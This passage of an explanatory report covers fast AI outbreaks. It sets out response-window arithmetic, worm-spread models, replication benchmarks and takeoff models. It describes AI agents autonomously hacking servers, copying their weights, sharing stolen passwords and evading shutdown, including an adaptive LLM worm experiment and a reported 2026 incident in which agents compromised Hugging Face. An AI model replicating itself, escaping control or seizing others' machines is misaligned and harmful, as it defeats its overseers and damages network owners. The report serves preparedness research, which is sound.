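# AI outbreaks that unfold in days or weeks, and the human capacity to respond

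## What is a fast AI outbreak, and what must people do before it is too late?

An AI outbreak is an episode in which AI systems act outside the control of the people responsible for them and gain access, resources or more copies of themselves. The word and some of the reasoning come from public health. An outbreak starts somewhere, spreads, and stays manageable only if people find it early enough. When one unfolds over days or weeks, people have time to intervene, but little time to find out what is happening, argue about it and reach the person who can order a shutdown.

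Most of these systems are agents, AI models that pursue a task through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an agent as at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools, and adds that an agent may contain several sub-agents. The document is voluntary guidance from NIST (the US standards institute), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency). The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of the usual "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order requires it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so the term does not indicate how clever the systems are.

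An AI agent runs on a trained model, which is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model. A "copy" can therefore mean either another running instance or a duplicate of the file. A developer can start a thousand more instances in its own data centre and switch them all off again, but it has no switch for a copy of the weights on somebody else's machine. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that extra instances need no new training but do need computation, memory and energy, and that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can accomplish.

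### From misbehaviour to loss of control

NIST, NSA and CISA call it a control incident when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, and a near-miss when something stops short of that but carried a foreseeable risk of it. An agent might misbehave without causing an outbreak, for example by submitting a form that nobody asked it to submit and then stopping. In an outbreak, the agents also gain something that lets them carry on or reach further, such as a password, a machine or a copy of themselves. The agencies exclude cases in which an attacker steered the agent. This probably matters more for assigning blame than for timing a response, since responders may not know in the first hours whether anyone is steering.

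An outbreak may end in loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition referred instead to "no clear path to regaining control", wording that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps. The newer definition is more useful for thinking about time, because regaining control can be extremely costly even when there is a clear path to it.

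In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research institute RAND defined loss of control as a failure of oversight in which people do not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. By that definition, people may lose control near the start of an outbreak, whereas by the definition of Bengio and colleagues they lose it near the end. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts of an outbreak on its second day and still disagree about whether humans have lost control.

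Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reviewed 130 works for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and drew 12 scenarios from them. It sorted these by severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm, and arrived at three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers events below the level of a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and, in Apollo's usage, ends in human extinction. The outbreaks that matter here are those that people could still limit to one of the two lower degrees if they acted in time. Nobody has shown that current systems can cause strict loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says the evidence so far concerns component capabilities, such as autonomous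 replication and resistance to shutdown.

### Three speeds

People who call AI dangers "fast" may mean that AI capabilities are growing quickly, that one outbreak is spreading quickly, or that its harm will soon become irreversible, and these happen on different timescales.

AI capabilities grow over months and years. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. This growth affects what an outbreak could do and the length of the warning period, the time before an outbreak when signs of the danger are visible. Researchers disagree about how abrupt the takeoff would be, meaning the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between consequential changes to AI systems with the time people need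 to assess each change and adapt the safeguards. If the changes come faster than people can do this, safeguards lag behind. They add that a lag by itself proves little, since existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer may hold the system back until new ones are ready.

Spread concerns a single episode, so a model whose capabilities have not changed for a year could still gain a great deal of access in an afternoon if it found a badly secured network. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins cautions that replicating a full large language model across a network takes far more resources than copying a small worm (a self-spreading program). But an outbreak can happen without moving the model's weights, because agents can stay in their developer's data centre and still spread by taking over accounts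 and machines elsewhere.

An outbreak can become irreversible early or late, however fast it spreads. If ten thousand agents overran one data centre within an hour, the operator could still end the outbreak by cutting the power. If one agent spent a week sending a single copy of its weights to an unknown server, the outbreak would hardly have spread, but nobody could be sure of undoing it once the transfer finished. Serious harm might still not follow, because the copy would need hardware. The speed of spread and the speed at which an outbreak becomes irreversible do interact. Somani and colleagues warn that containment (stopping an outbreak from spreading further) may not work if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

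### Seconds, weeks and years

People cannot respond in time to an episode that lasts seconds. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) describes systems of many agents that compete for resources so quickly that they deplete energy or financial liquidity before a person can step in. He proposes circuit breakers that interrupt such systems automatically, like trading halts on stock exchanges or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. People decide in advance which conditions trip the breaker.

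At the other extreme, some changes take years. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outside observers might detect loss of control, includes cases in which it builds up through drift and dependency, without any discrete event, as people drop out of the systems that govern their collective life. People have plenty of time to meet in these cases, but nothing forces them to do so on any particular day.

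When an outbreak unfolds over days or weeks, the outcome can depend on how institutions work: whether anyone reads the alerts at the weekend, how long engineers take to trace what happened, and who may order a costly shutdown. Fast and slow processes can also overlap. A three-week outbreak may consist of steps that each take a second, and it may follow years of growing dependence on AI that have made a shutdown far more disruptive.

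### Notice, understand, decide, act

To respond to such an outbreak, people must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act. NIST, NSA and CISA divide the work differently, into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting, while Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, response and recovery. Neither list makes deciding a separate stage, although a response can stall there even when people have all the facts.

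Noticing ends when someone able to act knows that something is wrong, so an unread log entry does not count. The detection lag is the time from the start of the outbreak to that moment, and it can be longer than the attack itself. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities in general.

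Understanding an outbreak means finding out which systems are involved, what they have reached, whether any model weights have been exfiltrated, and whether the outbreak is accidental or adversarial. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental outbreaks, which stop once people break the links between the interacting systems, from adversarial ones, in which an AI adapts to the countermeasures. Responders who mistake an adversarial outbreak for an accidental one may break those links and end their response too early.

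Deciding requires someone with the authority to choose and a standard for choosing. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Acting comes next and covers everything from the order until containment holds. People can remove the cause afterwards, but they must do so before relaxing containment. Otherwise, as Gruetzemacher notes, conditions return to what they were before.

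### The response window

The response window is the time from the start of an outbreak until people can no longer stop or undo it at an acceptable cost. Write *W* for its length, and *N*, *U*, *D* and *A* for the time that noticing, understanding, deciding and acting take. The response succeeds if

*N* + *U* + *D* + *A* < *W*.

The idea is old in computer security. Schwartau expresses it as *P* > *D* + *R*, where *P* is how long a protective device holds, *D* is the time detection takes and *R* is the time reaction takes. His example is a jewellery shop whose alarm and police response take 121 seconds in total. The shop's window pane protects it only if the glass resists a hammer for longer than that; otherwise it just delays the robbers. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, uses the same idea to define control, which fails for an operation when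 the accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the window is 120 hours. Responders take 60 hours to notice the outbreak, 24 to understand it, 12 to decide what to do and 36 to act. That adds up to 132 hours, so the response comes 12 hours too late. When they notice the outbreak, they have only 60 hours left to do 72 hours of work.

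| Change to the response (invented figures) | Total time | Against a window of 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132 hours | 12 hours late |
| Instant decision | 120 hours | level, nothing to spare |
| Understanding in half the time | 120 hours | level, nothing to spare |
| Action in half the time | 114 hours | 6 hours to spare |
| Detection lag cut by half | 102 hours | 18 hours to spare |

Even a leader who decides immediately only catches up, whereas halving the detection lag saves 30 hours. This ranking depends on the invented numbers, and if someone noticed the outbreak within minutes, speeding up other stages would matter more. In any outbreak, though, speeding up a stage can't save more time than that stage takes.

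Public health officials already use a "7-1-7" target, which allows seven days to detect a threat, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the early response. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* covers 41 events in five countries. Only 22 of the events met the detection target, and detection took a median of six days and a maximum of 157. In Thailand, according to the newer *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, between 73 and 85 per cent of the events with usable records met each individual target, but only 410 of 827 met all three. A country that only just meets every target takes fifteen days, which is longer than some AI outbreaks would allow.

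### Where the sum misleads

In practice the stages overlap, whereas simply adding up their times assumes that each one starts when the last has finished. Engineers can isolate one group of machines while they are still investigating another. The investigation may also uncover an intrusion that nobody had noticed, so that part of the response has to start again.

Responders can also act before they understand what is happening. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the three agencies want shutdown policies to cover outages of the monitoring systems as well as unintended activity. An operator with such a policy stops the agents when it can no longer see what they are doing, even if it has no evidence of anything worse. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers during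 an evaluation. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, Eurasia Review reports. In the invented example, responders who postponed the 24 hours spent working out what was happening would finish in time, at hour 108. The drawbacks are some needless stops and the risk of stopping only the machines that responders know about.

The 120-hour window could be longer or shorter, depending partly on how much damage people will accept. In Gruetzemacher's most severe class of incident, responders shut down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. A government willing to do that has a longer window than one that is not. Partial containment can also lengthen the window by slowing the spread, while an adversarial system that reacts to the first countermeasures may shorten it.

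Above all, nobody knows how long the window is while it is open. The shopkeeper can test the glass beforehand, but responders to an outbreak may not know when it began, so at hour 60 of the example they don't know that 60 hours have passed or that 60 remain. The length may remain partly uncertain even afterward. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that failure to recover by a chosen date does not prove a loss is permanent, and that anyone who claims it is permanent must explain why there is no realistic way to recover. During the outbreak, responders can estimate the time left from how fast the agents are gaining machines and copies, but the estimate may well be too long because it is based only on the part of the outbreak they have found.

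## What determines how fast an AI outbreak can spread?

An outbreak spreads as fast as its agents can take over machines or start new copies of themselves, and it continues for as long as they can find more machines to run on. Agents spread faster because they work in parallel, don't sleep and can share what they discover. The limits are mostly physical. A large model needs expensive hardware, and the owner of that hardware pays for its electricity and can switch it off.

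### Growth by doubling

If every copy produces new copies at a steady rate, the number of copies after a time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *N*₀ is the number at the start and *d* is the doubling time, the time in which the number doubles. Take an invented outbreak that starts with 100 copies and doubles every 12 hours. Two days contain four doublings, which makes 1,600 copies. Seven days contain fourteen, which makes about 1.6 million, unless the hardware runs out first.

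It probably would run out. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, describe the spread of a computer worm with an equation long familiar from the study of epidemics:

d*a*/d*t* = *K* · *a* · (1 − *a*).

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected, and *K* is the number of others that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start. Early on, 1 − *a* is almost 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/*K* hours. Later, infected machines increasingly find others that are already infected, and the number of infected machines levels off. The table applies the equation to the invented outbreak, assuming that only 20,000 machines within reach can run a copy.

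| Time since the start (invented figures) | Copies, unlimited hardware | Copies, 20,000 usable machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 400 | about 390 |
| 2 days | 1,600 | about 1,490 |
| 4 days | 25,600 | about 11,300 |
| 7 days | about 1.6 million | about 19,800 |

On the second day, the two outbreaks differ by little more than a hundred copies, so responders could hardly tell from the count alone which one they faced. By the seventh day, one is about 80 times the size of the other. To forecast an outbreak, responders need to estimate both its doubling time and the hardware it can reach.

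The doubling time also determines how fast responders must remove copies. An outbreak that doubles every 12 hours grows by about 5.8 per cent an hour (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 12), so responders must remove more than that share of the existing copies each hour to shrink it. That is just over 90 copies an hour when there are 1,600, but just over 90,000 an hour when there are 1.6 million, which no team could manage by hand. Slower removal still gains time. If responders remove 3 per cent an hour, the doubling time rises from 12 hours to about 25.

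### Worms that spread in minutes

Staniford and colleagues fitted their equation to Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in July 2001. At first each infected server found about 1.8 other vulnerable servers an hour. When the worm became active again eleven days later, the rate was only about 0.7, which suggests that owners had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in between. The repairs also slowed the worm's spread among unrepaired servers, because each copy had to search longer for its next target.

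The three researchers then worked out how much faster a better-designed worm could be. A worm of this kind spends most of its time on its first 10,000 or so victims, and one that started with a list of likely targets could skip that phase. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm with such a list, faster scanning and less duplicated searching infected nearly all of them in roughly 15 minutes. They called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about everyone's fifteen minutes of fame. They also estimated that a "flash worm" with an almost complete list could infect nearly every vulnerable server on the internet in under 30 seconds. Every machine in the simulated network could reach every other, so these times are closer to lower limits than to forecasts.

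In January 2003 a real worm, Slammer (also known as Sapphire), came close to them. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and that the worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines. It had no destructive function, but its traffic put cash machines out of action and caused flight cancellations.

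Slammer's growth fell below the exponential curve after about three minutes, because its copies were competing for the same network connections. Many network operators began to block its traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could, so the blocking eased the congestion without reducing the number of infections. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could work against a worm this fast.

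Slower worms can also be dangerous, because they can be harder to notice. Staniford and colleagues described a worm that would travel only along connections people were already making, for instance when they shared files. They argued that because it would produce almost no unusual traffic, it could take over as many as 10 million machines before anyone found it. Similarly, a slow outbreak among AI agents that attracts no attention could have more time to spread than a fast one that people notice on the first day.

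### Why a large model travels slowly

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and fitted, with its addressing information, into a single 404-byte packet. Any computer that ran the vulnerable Microsoft database software could also run the worm. A large AI model is far too big for a single packet, and not every computer it could break into would be able to run it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines an agent's self-replication as deploying a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. This requires the model's weights, the agent's program code and the software environment in which both run. The weights are by far the largest part.

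Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, about 2.5 billion times the size of Slammer's packet. That is 8 trillion bits, so a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours to transfer them. At a tenth of that speed the transfer takes 22 hours, and at ten times the speed it takes 13 minutes. If a machine sends ten copies at once over the same connection, each takes ten times as long because they share its capacity.

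Smaller models can spread faster because they take less time to transfer. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used open-weight models, which anyone can download. The largest was about 119 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in 16 minutes. In some runs, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from machine to machine. Network capacity therefore rules out an outbreak of model copies that doubles every few seconds, but it easily allows one that doubles several times a day.

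The receiving machine matters more, because models of this size run on graphics processors (GPUs) with a great deal of memory. The largest model in Palisade's tests needed two high-end GPUs, and the smaller ones needed one each. Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding servers that are well equipped, reachable and badly protected. They expect this obstacle to shrink as models become smaller and more organisations install GPUs.

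Agents could also rent hardware, but then money would limit them. Air and colleagues estimate that one suitable GPU rents for 1 to 2 dollars an hour. At that rate, the 1,600 copies in the invented outbreak would cost at most 3,200 dollars an hour on the second day, which a successful fraud might conceivably pay for. The 1.6 million copies on the seventh day would cost between 1.6 and 3.3 million dollars an hour, and that many GPUs may not be available to rent. Stolen hardware costs the agents nothing, but its owners may notice their own work slowing down.

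Other steps need people or their documents. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) first tested the components of replication, it found that models could start up rented machines at cloud providers but struggled with the identity checks that financial and other companies apply to new customers. An agent could pay or deceive somebody to help, but would have to wait for that person. People also have to manufacture, deliver and connect new GPUs, which usually takes longer than the outbreaks considered here would last, so the world's stock of hardware is practically fixed during an outbreak.

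These factors limit the number of model copies. When agents instead spread by taking over accounts and small devices, which rely on other machines to run the model, the computing capacity of those machines limits the spread.

### Agents that pool what they learn

AI agents can share a useful password as soon as one of them finds it, whereas a human attacker has to tell colleagues, who may be asleep. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents carried out thousands of actions across two organisations, according to preliminary company reports reviewed in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026).

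The most detailed measurements of this kind of teamwork come from a laboratory experiment. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm directed by a language model, an open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. The worm examined each machine and devised an attack to suit it, whereas an ordinary worm uses a fixed method. The researchers released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. Each run lasted seven days, without human help.

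The worm installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines per run and took about five days to reach half of the network. Its agents shared every password they found, divided the targets among themselves, and told each new copy which machines remained. Agents on machines without a GPU sent their queries to agents that had one. If a GPU machine dropped out, the others took over its share.

The agents also made up for a low success rate by trying again. A single attempt to take full control of a machine succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, five would give about a 94 per cent chance of at least one success, and the worm would soon have controlled almost every machine. But the agents gained full control of only 23.1 machines on average in a week. Copy after copy apparently failed on some machines, as one might expect when all the copies use the same model and share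 its weaknesses.

The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, by about three a day, and then levelled off. The doubling formula doesn't describe this outbreak. In a network of 33 machines, new copies soon have little left to attack, so we can't tell from this experiment whether growth would become exponential in a network of 33,000. The outbreak was slow because the model had to answer hundreds of queries for each target. Guan and colleagues note that this gives defenders more time than a conventional worm would, but they expect this advantage to shrink as hardware and models improve.

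Their set-up favoured the worm. The researchers had planted at least one security flaw in each machine, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm also drew on a shared pool of GPUs outside the network, so a real one that started from a single GPU might well have spread more slowly. In a separate test, the researchers' worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. On the other hand, they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and its model was far from the best available.

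The repairs that held back Code Red would probably do less to slow an AI outbreak, since an agent that finds one flaw closed can look for another. It can learn about flaws that became public after its developer trained the model. On three extra machines with such flaws, the agents read the published warnings and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Surviving agents can also retake a machine that responders have cleaned, so a copy counts towards the earlier 5.8 per cent only if it stays removed.

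### What replication tests have found

Researchers took replication seriously well before AI agents could do it. In 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, set out a "rogue replication" threat model, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic later stopped using autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. Over roughly the same period, models became much better at replicating.

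UK AISI's RepliBench tests measure how well models can do each part of the process: obtaining model weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5 per cent of attempts across 11 groups of tasks, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. They did best at the early stages of obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

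RepliBench simulates some outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, and tests each step of replication separately. UK AISI explains that this makes it better at ruling replication out than at proving it possible. A model probably cannot replicate if it cannot perform every step, but even one that can perform each step separately may fail to complete the whole sequence.

Air and colleagues tested the whole chain in May 2026 by telling agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered questions. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33 per cent. A larger Qwen model managed 19 per cent. Commercial models cannot access their own weights, so the researchers had them copy Qwen's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February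 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave one instruction to a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a new copy there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland then spread to India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. However, this was a single demonstration, and the researchers had chosen the machines in advance and made sure that each agent could find the next one. In the laboratory version of the chain, which used the larger Qwen model, success rates fell to 9 per cent at the second step and 6 per cent at the third.

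A replication took between 30 and 60 minutes. For a rough estimate, suppose every attempt takes an hour, whether or not it succeeds. At a success rate of 33 per cent, each copy would produce another every three hours on average, and the number of copies would double in about two hours. At 6 per cent, the number would double in a little under 12 hours, about as fast as in the invented outbreak. Both estimates depend on a constant supply of vulnerable servers with the right GPU, which is the assumption least likely to hold.

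These results also measure ability, since the researchers told the agents to spread. It is harder to test whether agents would spread without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests this with two scenarios. In one, agents are given the ordinary job of distributing a service's workload across machines, and the researchers check whether they replicate themselves in the process. In the other, an automated process keeps shrinking the services that the agents have deployed. In its 2025 report, UK AISI described the evidence of self-replication outside controlled settings as limited.

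### Attack speed without defenders

An agent that can copy itself onto an open server may still fail in a real network, where it must complete a long series of different steps. UK AISI tests this on a cyber range, a practice network in which a model has to find nine hidden pieces of text, called flags, that together make up an attack. The 2025 report gives results for the first three flags, each tested separately. Models were increasingly able to reach the easiest one, but success rates remained low for the other two. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these results are better evidence of what was difficult then than of what agents can do now.

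More recent figures measure single steps. In the ExploitGym benchmark, agents must turn a known software fault into a working attack. Siddik lists 157 successes out of 898 for Claude Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5. Nobody can convert such a score into a doubling time. Siddik notes that cyber benchmarks differ in their tasks, in the software around the model and in what they count as success, and that none estimates how likely a real incident is. They also don't show how long a success would take against people trying to prevent it.

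The Palisade targets had no intrusion detection and no limits on repeated attempts. Each also stored the login details for the whole machine in a place an intruder could find, which real web applications rarely do. Real defences would probably increase the doubling time by lowering the success rates and lengthening each attempt. The size of the increase is unknown, because neither the Palisade tests nor the worm experiment included a defender.

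Air and colleagues argue that agents could copy themselves faster than people can respond by hand. They compare the 30 to 60 minutes needed per copy with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. The comparison is suggestive, but it is between laboratory attacks on undefended servers and real intrusions, many of them by people trying to stay hidden. Agents that copy a hundred gigabytes every hour and occupy expensive GPUs might be detected much sooner, or they might go unnoticed in a data centre where such transfers happen daily. There is no common measure of how fast attackers and defenders act. To get one, researchers would have to put agents and a working security team on the same network and time both.

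## How much warning would come before an outbreak?

Replication tests serve as a warning because they reveal an ability before it appears in an outbreak. Such general warning has often come months or years ahead, and more probably will. But nobody can count on a sign that a particular outbreak is about to begin, since an AI system may gain a dangerous ability gradually and then use it for the first time without notice.

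Researchers have argued about takeoff speeds since at least 2008. Much of that debate is about whether people would see very capable AI coming, and whether they could still prepare once they did.

### The takeoff dispute

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, would leave people time to build new institutions. In a moderate one, lasting months or years, they could use the political and security systems they already had but could hardly create new ones. In a fast one, lasting minutes, hours or days, everything would depend on earlier preparations. A four-day outbreak could still happen during a slow takeoff.

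Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea of recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), expected little warning. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he pointed to human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people can do things far beyond any chimpanzee. If modest changes to a design can have such large effects, researchers might go from an unimpressive system to a dangerous one in a few steps, especially once the AI does the redesigning.

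The economist Robin Hanson, who debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, replied that progress mostly comes from many small innovations, which spread between competitors. One project would therefore be unlikely to leave everyone else behind overnight, and the rest of the world would notice the change. But Hanson thought the change could still be fast. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he extrapolated from the agricultural and industrial revolutions and suggested that the world economy might come to double every week to month.

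Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the economy. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He answered the argument from evolution by saying that natural selection had not consistently favoured the skills that produce technology, whereas AI developers constantly work on useful skills and should see gradual gains. His slow takeoff could still be over in a few years, which is moderate in Bostrom's terms.

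An outbreak may come before any economic upheaval large enough to serve as a warning. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mostly in work whose results are easy to check, such as software development and mathematics. Finding security flaws is also work of this kind, so AI could become much better at the skills an outbreak requires while economic growth barely changed.

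### When AI improves AI

The main argument for a sudden jump is a feedback loop in which better AI does more and better research on AI, which produces better AI still. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group of 22 that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, model the loop with an equation from the economics of innovation:

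d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) · *E*^(*λ*).

*A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra labour helps, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Whether progress speeds up or fades then depends on the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*. If *r* is greater than 1, each improvement speeds up the next. If *r* is less than 1, progress fades because the growing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the growth in research labour.

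Chan and colleagues use historical estimates of 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. They assume that software quality takes 4.5 months to double the first time, roughly the recent pace. Each further doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. The table extends their calculation to other dates.

| Time since AI took over all AI research | Pace of progress | Time for what is now a year's progress |
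|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 × | 12 months |
| 6 months | about 1.5 × | about 8 months |
| 12 months | about 2.7 × | about 4.5 months |
| 17 months | about 10 × | about 5 weeks |
| 18 months | about 20 × | under 3 weeks |

So the same equation can produce more than a year of fast but recognisable progress and then a jump within weeks. At about 19 months it gives infinite progress, which is impossible, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit. The models also leave out shortages of hardware and data. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025), at the research group Forethought, roughly estimated a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Ten years of progress in one year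 is an average of a year's progress every five weeks.

For a jump to take only weeks, the loop would have to repeat several times in that period, but training a leading model can take three months or longer. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth cannot shoot up towards infinity unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Developers might shorten the loop by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but nobody knows how far that can go.

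The pace would also have to jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 to do one day of a researcher's work. The hardware could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI that matches top experts needs no more computing power than today's. The calculation in the table includes no immediate boost from this workforce. If the whole workforce arrived at once, the first doubling might take far less than 4.5 months, but only if millions of AI researchers could work usefully in parallel without waiting for hardware to run their experiments. Having more researchers can't always make up for less talent, either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises a standard model because it implies that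 enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher.

Even the assumption that *r* exceeds 1 is uncertain. The central estimates for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the fields the 90 per cent range extends well below 1. The estimates also come from years in which the amount of hardware grew very quickly, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on more hardware. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and including those would raise the estimates of *r*.

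### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without any more people or hardware. Their answer is a product of three quantities, which must exceed 1:

- how strongly algorithms improve when research effort grows (about 1)
- how strongly research effort grows when AI becomes more capable (unknown)
- how strongly capability grows when algorithms improve (about 6.5).

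The unknown quantity must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Capability here means a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the real figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points over roughly the same period, so the average gain was about 9 per cent a point. The staff probably overestimated the gain, which would make the average lower, but the most recent points may well have added more than the early ones. Cunningham and a co-author, Whitfill, call the calibration very loose in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues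 also conclude that the loop is still below the threshold but probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers provide only one independent estimate.

People might not notice when the loop crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold where the whole research process becomes unstable, which need not happen at any particular level of intelligence, so a benchmark score would not reveal it. Crossing it might also lead to only a brief spurt of progress. For example, if software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress then depends on parts of the research that AI may not be able to help with.

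Newer evidence suggests that progress has already sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written roughly six weeks after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a METR investigation at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The speed-up doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself, because a company may be adding hardware and staff at the same time. Mowshowitz says there are no clear bottlenecks, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

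The acceleration is clear only in data that include Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single step. People outside the company therefore get less warning, because they learn about an acceleration only when the company publishes figures or lets an investigator in.

### How slow growth can end in a sudden outbreak

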